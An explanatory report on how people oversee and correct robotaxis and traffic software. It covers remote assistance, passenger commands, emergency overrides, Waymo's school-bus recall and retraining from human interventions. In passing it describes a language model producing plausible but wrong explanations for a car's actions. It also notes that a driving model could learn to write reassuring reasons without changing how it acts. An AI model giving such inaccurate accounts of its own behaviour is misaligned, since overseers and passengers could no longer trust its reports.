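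Koopman, a safety researcher, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe together. Readers can accept this conclusion even if they wouldn't call the assistants drivers. In Austin, the car had stopped on its own but then broke the law when acting with its assistant.

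#### Remote driving

Tesla's remote staff can take direct control of a car as a last resort. The car must be stopped or nearly stopped when they take over, and they can drive it at up to 10 mph. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists three crashes with a remote operator in control. The cars hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The speed limit probably kept these crashes minor.

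Crash reports contain only crashes, so every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Calculating a collision rate would also require the number of times remote staff drove a car without hitting anything, which Tesla has not published.

Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder. It moves the car forward a short distance at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in its February 2026 letter that staff had used the tool only in training.

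### What a passenger can change

A passenger in a Waymo robotaxi can change the destination, press a button to make the car pull over, or call support. Tesla's passengers can also talk to remote staff, who can change the route. These controls affect where the car goes, but not how it drives. Deng and He interviewed robotaxi users in China, who complained about overcautious driving and fixed pickup and drop-off points.

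A car can pull over only once it finds somewhere suitable, and sometimes it finds nowhere. Engadget reported that during floods in San Francisco in November 2026, one Waymo car sat in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. That is good advice on a busy road but could be bad advice in rising water, which the passenger may be able to judge better than the car.

#### Spoken driving instructions

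Research systems give passengers some influence over how the car drives. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026), a language model reduces whatever the passenger says to "fast", "comfort" or "stop" and asks for confirmation. The confirmed command goes to a network trained by trial and error, which controls the car's speed. A second language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the command. If it does, a third writes an explanation, for example that the car is slowing down because of a traffic light.

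Braoui and colleagues tested the "fast" and "comfort" networks in 25 simulated runs each, without a collision. The "fast" network averaged 4.51 m/s and the "comfort" network 4.40 m/s, a difference of under 3%. However, the "fast" network kept an average gap of 3.0 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 6.4 seconds for the "comfort" network. A passenger who chose the "fast" network would therefore have followed the vehicle ahead more closely but arrived hardly any earlier, at least on this short stretch of road with two traffic lights.

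The language model interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly, but the one error was serious because it mistook a request to stop for a request for comfort. There were only 11 requests to stop, so the true error rate for them could be from well under 1% to about 41%. The confirmation step should catch such errors if the passenger is listening, but it takes time, so a button is better for emergencies. At 50 km/h, the car travels 42 metres during three seconds of conversation, then another 32 metres while braking at 3 m/s², the most this design allows.

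The explanations are also weak, because the model that writes them receives the command, the car's action and a summary of the surroundings, but nothing from inside the driving network. It is instructed to pick the most safety-relevant thing nearby. In one example, it wrote that the car was accelerating to "smoothly merge with traffic ahead". That would have sounded friendly and plausible to a passenger, but it was almost certainly wrong, because the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes.

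#### When the car should refuse

In Braoui and colleagues' design, a request to go faster never justifies speeding or running a red light, because training penalises both whatever the passenger wants. The command to stop works differently. The reward for it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the car is standing still} \\ -50 & \text{if it keeps its speed or accelerates} \\ 0 & \text{if it is still braking.} \end{cases}$$

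This formula does not take into account where the car stops, so the car receives the same reward for stopping in the middle of an intersection as on a quiet street.

A better rule would depend on what the passenger is likely to know. The car can usually judge better than she can whether there is room to go faster, so it should refuse requests that would exceed its normal safety limits. But she may know that there is smoke in the cabin or that someone's coat is caught in the door, which the car's sensors might miss. An emergency stop should therefore take effect at once unless stopping there would clearly be more dangerous than the emergency, as on a railway crossing. An ordinary request to get out can wait for the next safe kerb, as long as the car tells her that it has accepted the request and roughly how long stopping will take.

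### How police and firefighters stop or move a driverless car

California also requires each driverless-car company to give emergency workers a plan that explains how to contact remote staff, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to turn off the automation, and how to remove the car from the road. Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so an officer can get in and drive once the automation is off.

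Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi have no manual controls, so nobody at the scene can get in and drive them. If one is blocking a fire engine, somebody has to direct it remotely, tow it or push it. In its letter, Tesla cites such situations as a reason for remote driving, which avoids the wait for someone to move the car by hand. But a fire, flood or power cut can also disrupt the mobile network that remote driving depends on. A car without manual controls therefore needs some way for people at the scene to release its brakes and roll it aside.

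Police also direct traffic in person, and a driverless car has to recognise this without a phone call. In November 2026, California highway patrol officers were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, weaving across the lanes with their lights on. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes how a Waymo car tried to pass them. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car briefly used the shoulder before police blocked that too. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, mainly because the company's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones.

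*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the crash that led to the second. In May, a car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

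The car had recognised the signal, so better detection of hand signals would not have been enough. A human driver knows that an order to stop remains in force when the officer is out of sight. Software needs to store the order and wait for a signal that cancels it. But the officer may leave without giving that signal, so after a while the car should ask a remote assistant to check.

### Overriding signals and alerts

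An operator in a traffic centre can typically select a different timing plan, keep a light green for longer or switch an intersection to flashing lights. Fire engines in many cities can request a green light directly with a transmitter. On some motorways, software lowers the speed limit when sensors detect a queue, and an operator can reverse this if a camera shows that the road is clear.

Traffic signals are deliberately slow to change because the controller has to stop the crossing traffic and give pedestrians time to finish crossing before it can give another direction a green light. Someone walking at 1.07 m/s, a common assumption in US signal timing, needs 14 seconds to cross a 15-metre road. A fire engine at 50 km/h covers about 195 metres in that time, so it has to request a green light at least that far ahead. US guidance allows cities to shorten the pedestrians' time for emergency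 vehicles, which lets the fire engine through sooner but leaves people who are already crossing less time to finish.

A traffic operator's mistake is less dangerous than a remote driver's, because a separate device in the roadside cabinet checks the lights. If two crossing directions get a green light at once, the device switches all the lights to flashing. It can't protect against an order that is legal but foolish, such as sending motorway traffic onto a street that is already full. It also can't help when an operator dismisses a true alert as false, since nothing then prompts the software to act.

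### Does the person just approve?

Human oversight achieves little if the person approves every result the software produces. Some of the clearest evidence that this happens comes from traffic enforcement. The Baltimore reviewer who approved a speeding ticket for a stationary car and the officers who stopped Denise Green could each have found the mistake in a few seconds.

The share of camera cases that reviewers reject, which an authority might cite as proof that they are careful, is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases were wrong. Suppose a camera reports 1,000 drivers and the reviewers reject 20, or 2%. They may have found every error if 20 reports were wrong, but they missed at least 80 if 100 were wrong.

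A better test is to mix in cases with a known answer, such as a video of a parked car with a false speed reading, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 59 out of 59, the authority can be about 95% confident that the reviewers miss fewer than one in twenty errors of this kind. May Mobility could run the same test in simulation by asking its staff to approve or reject unsafe manoeuvres.

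Giving reviewers evidence and enough time to check it also helps. A car travelling at the 38 mph on the Baltimore ticket would have moved 8.5 metres between two photographs taken half a second apart, so a reviewer could detect the error by comparing the car's position in each photograph with the lane markings. Reviewers are less likely to catch such errors when they are under pressure to work fast. Waymo scores its remote assistants on handling time as well as correctness, but it also withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake until they retrain. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours a day at their screens.

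The school bus failure in Austin was different because the car had stopped and sent the assistant a neutral question, not a proposal to approve. Training staff only to resist the software's suggestions would not have prevented this error. A company would also have to measure how often its staff misread a picture when the software suggests nothing.

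## Do people's corrections last?

A remote assistant's answer or a police officer's signal resolves only the situation at hand. To prevent the same error from recurring, someone has to change the system itself, and the change has to keep working on other streets and after later updates. Waymo's effort to make its robotaxis wait for school buses is an unusually well-documented attempt at such a change.

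### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its extended stop arm. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

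In November, Austin's school district, Austin ISD, wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. One car passed a bus moments after a student had walked in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

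Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an earlier update, dated 20 August, that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the path. The feature was sensible and the new predictions may have been better on average, but the combination caused cars to break the law.

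Waymo found the cause in October. It installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when all of them already had the new software. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the installation took until 17 November. The old software can't explain the violations of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB is investigating along with others in Austin.

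In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported completing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

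### How many clean encounters prove a fix?

Both statements can be true, and neither gives the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks have passed since. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before the correction and 30 after it, most would have come after, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports that the real counts are confidential.

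A better measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Suppose that a car has a chance $p$ of passing the bus illegally each time. As in the signal controller's 299 trials, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which $n$ encounters without a violation would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so } p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

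To show that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If there is one violation, it needs about 4,750 encounters. The test is practical because a fleet of 3,000 cars would collect 3,000 encounters in a week if each car met one stopped bus that week.

The encounters have to resemble the ones that matter. Three thousand encounters with buses seen from behind on a straight road would provide little evidence of how the software handles a bus seen from a side street, as in Atlanta. The count should also restart after any update that could affect the behaviour, because the August release shows that a clean record with one version of the software does not carry over to the next.

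Citations are a weaker basis than violations. If only a quarter of violations lead to a citation, a company needs 12,000 encounters without a citation to support the same claim. Even so, Waymo's reply is worth something. Between March and November there were about 20 school weeks. Applying the same formula to weeks gives an upper bound of

$$\frac{3}{20} = 0.15 \text{ citations per week},$$

a tenth of the rate at which Austin had been recording violations. If Waymo's statement is accurate and the district enforced the law as before, the cars have improved a good deal, although about five citations per school year would still be possible. The improvement may be due to later changes, since the November correction did not prevent the violations in January.

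Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations that Austin's schools recorded that school year, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But Austin also has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so whether Waymo's cars are better depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requires Waymo to provide its half of that comparison, the number of encounters for every vehicle.

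### Changing a rule or a map

Waymo's correction gave waiting for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Engineers can read and install a priority rule like this quickly. The first cars received this one six days after the company decided to release it.

However, rules can interfere with one another, as the original fault shows. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, a rule that always puts the bus first could keep the car in the ambulance's path. So engineers have to run new tests for buses and also rerun the old ones for emergency vehicles. A rule also corrects only the cause it was written for. The new order of priorities did not prevent the violation of 12 January, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

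Editing a map is quicker still. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and carried on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather-related limits the same day to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The change doesn't alter the neural network, so it can't make the network forget anything. But it doesn't teach the car to handle water either, so the protection ends wherever the map or the weather forecast is wrong. Waymo called the change an interim remedy while it developed a final one. Map edits also become outdated, and cars will keep avoiding a reopened road if nobody deletes its closure from the map.

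Correcting one cause of an error can leave others in place, as happened with Waymo's cars in construction zones. In six incidents in April 2026, the cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better list of planned closures would not correct a wrong priority in the software. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating them on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, after this correction, its cars entered construction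 zones again, which led to California's freeway ban.

### Retraining on the moments when people stepped in

Engineers can also change the network itself by training it on situations where people had to correct it. These situations are valuable because recordings of good drivers contain few mistakes. A network trained only on those recordings may drift towards the kerb and have no example of how to get back.

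Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how badly such errors can accumulate. If a network errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations the expert would encounter, its total error over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $\varepsilon T^2$, because each mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger:

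1. Train a first network, $\pi_1$, on a dataset $D$ of expert driving.
2. Let the current network, $\pi_i$, drive, and record every situation $s$ it gets into. In early rounds the expert can share the driving.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action $\pi^*(s)$ that they would have taken.
4. Add these examples to the dataset: $D \leftarrow D \cup \{(s, \pi^*(s))\}$.
5. Train the next network, $\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole dataset, and repeat from step 2.

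In a kart-racing computer game, a network trained in this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Training on more laps of ordinary expert driving did not produce the same improvement, because good laps are very similar.

People find it hard to name the right steering angle when they are not steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets a person take over whenever they think it necessary, and trains the network on what they do while in control. This suits cars with safety drivers, who take over anyway. But recording begins only after the person has reacted, so it may miss the moment when the network went wrong. A nervous driver who takes over needlessly will also train the network to drive too cautiously.

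Newer methods learn from the difference between what the person did and what the network was about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) extend each intervention a short way into the future. If a supervisor brakes for the pedestrian on the crossing, the network also learns to prefer braking to driving on in the situations it was about to reach, where the pedestrian would have been closer. Extending the intervention too far teaches the network the wrong lesson, because the pedestrian may have left the crossing by then.

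*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) alternates DAgger with a method called direct preference optimisation. For a situation $s$ in which an expert took over, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the expert's action, $a^-$ is the network's rejected action, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the network before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the old network restrains the new one. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In simulation, this improved driving compared with imitation alone.

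These methods can all damage behaviour that nobody complained about. DAgger offers some protection because it keeps the old examples, but the corrections may then be too rare to have much effect. If 3,000 of three million clips show a driver braking for a school bus, they make up only 0.1% of the data. If engineers count each of them 100 times, their share rises to about 9%, and the car may begin to hesitate beside every parked bus. The loss in the preference methods depends on the situations where somebody intervened, so it doesn't directly penalise the network for getting worse in situations where it had been driving well.

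### Why new training erases old training

The damage is usually worst when engineers train a network only on the new examples. The same internal numbers serve many purposes, and training changes whichever of them reduce the current error, even if an earlier skill depended on them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the training is the simplest defence. Another is to make the most important numbers harder to change, as Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*:

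$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's learned parameters, $F_i$ estimates how much the old skills depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect those skills. If $\lambda$ is too high, the network can't learn the correction, and if $\lambda$ is too low, the network forgets the old skills.

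Neither defence guarantees that a particular correction will survive. Suppose a company has made 200 corrections and each has a 99% chance of surviving an update. If they survive or fail independently, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%.$$

A company that updates its software every few weeks should therefore expect to lose some corrections, and needs to test all of them before each release. In the school-bus fault, a change to the predictions was enough to alter what an unchanged feature did, even without this kind of forgetting.

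### When the street changes around a camera

A traffic-monitoring system can get worse without any update, because its surroundings change. Suppose a camera is 8 metres up a pole, and the software uses the camera's angle to work out where vehicles are on the road. A point 60 metres away is 7.6 degrees below the horizontal. If wind or a careless repair tilts the camera down by one degree, the same spot in the image now shows a point only

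$$\frac{8}{\tan 8.6^\circ} \approx 53 \text{ metres}$$

away. The software will place a vehicle there 7 metres too far down the road, which is enough to put it on the wrong side of a stop line.

Networks also learn the background of the scenes they are trained on. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured this effect with fixed wildlife cameras. The network misidentified the animal in 19% of images from cameras it had been trained on and in 41% of images from new locations. The increase in errors may be smaller for traffic cameras, because vehicles are easier to recognise than partly hidden animals, but turning a camera towards another street creates the same problem.

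*Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) studied footage from a single thermal camera at a Danish harbour over eight months. The performance of software for detecting people and unusual events varied most closely with temperature, humidity, the time of day and how busy the scene was. When the researchers detected a change in conditions and retrained the software on new images, its later performance improved by an average of 25%. A model trained in February therefore performed much worse by summer, though the size and causes of the decline would differ for a road camera that records ordinary light.

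A correction for bad weather can also help one task and harm another. In *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance*, Bahnsen and Moeslund (2018) tested programs that erase rain and snow from traffic video. One program improved the separation of road users from the background by 19.7% but made it harder to track points from frame to frame. A city that used it to improve vehicle counts might get worse speed measurements.

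New road layouts affect rules and forecasts too. If a city moves a bike lane, an enforcement camera with the old map could report drivers who are parked legally. Forecasting models must handle roads and sensors added after training. The Californian motorway data in *TrafficStream* (Chen, Wang and Xie, 2021) grew from 655 sensors in 2011 to 871 in 2017. Each year, the method trains on the new sensors, old ones whose traffic patterns have changed, and a sample of past data, instead of retraining on everything. It also limits changes to important parameters, much as Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed.

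A traffic authority can detect many of these changes with regular hand counts. If a camera normally miscounts 2% of vehicles, a sample of 500 should contain about 10 errors. Chance alone will rarely produce 20, so finding that many in a month's sample is a good reason to check whether somebody has moved the camera.

### What operators' feedback leaves out

Traffic-centre operators can correct the software as part of their normal work by confirming or dismissing each alert. Engineers can then use these responses as labels for retraining. This takes little extra work, but the labels cover only events that the software reported.

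Suppose there are 100 crashes, and the software detects 80 of them and raises 40 false alarms. The operators label all 120 alerts correctly. Training on these labels can teach the model to suppress the 40 false alarms, but the labels include none of the 20 crashes the software missed. If the retrained model raises fewer alarms overall, it may even miss more crashes, while the centre's records show steady improvement because operators dismiss fewer alerts. To find the missed crashes, the centre has to compare the alerts with other records, such as emergency calls and tow-truck dispatches. Checking random samples of video without alerts would also work in principle, but almost all of it would show ordinary traffic.

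A dismissal is ambiguous as well. The operator may mean that there was no crash, that it had already been cleared, or that it didn't need her attention. If the software treats all of these as "no crash", it will learn to ignore real crashes. A separate button for each common reason would solve much of this, if there are few enough that a busy operator will use them. Retraining also goes wrong when an operator confirms everything, because this labels the software's errors as correct and makes them more likely. Engineers could test how far to trust the labels by adding cases with a known answer, as suggested earlier for camera reviewers.

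### Finding the cause and checking the repair

Violations that look the same on a school bus's camera can have different causes. NHTSA's December 2025 request therefore required a short explanation of the software's decisions in each case, and video synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements. Engineers could use such records to sort the violations as follows.

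| Cause | Evidence in the records | Repair | Test of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software calculates that the car is obstructing the bus | A plan to clear the bus's path | Rank waiting above making way | Replay the scene with the same prediction |
| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The question, the picture and the answer | A clearer picture or a second opinion | Give assistants cases with a known answer |
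| The software fails to detect the lights or stop arm | No active signal among the detections | More examples of that kind of bus | Change only the lights and replay the scene |

Waymo's recall report gives the first cause, and the NTSB's preliminary account contains the second. The third is only a possibility, but according to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has worked with Austin's schools to test the buses' lighting patterns.

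Sorting the later incidents by cause would show whether the November correction lasted. If some cars were still driving on to clear the bus's path, either the correction was incomplete or a later update undid it. If all the incidents had other causes, the correction worked and the cars had further faults. The recall query is meant to establish these causes.

The explanation has to come from the system's own records, because a driving model that writes out its reasons could learn to write "waiting for the school bus" without becoming more likely to wait.

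Engineers should remove anything else in the replay that could be making the car stop, such as a van in its lane. They should also switch off the bus's lights, retract its stop arm and check that the car drives on. A car that has learned to stop for every bus would fail this test but pass all the others.
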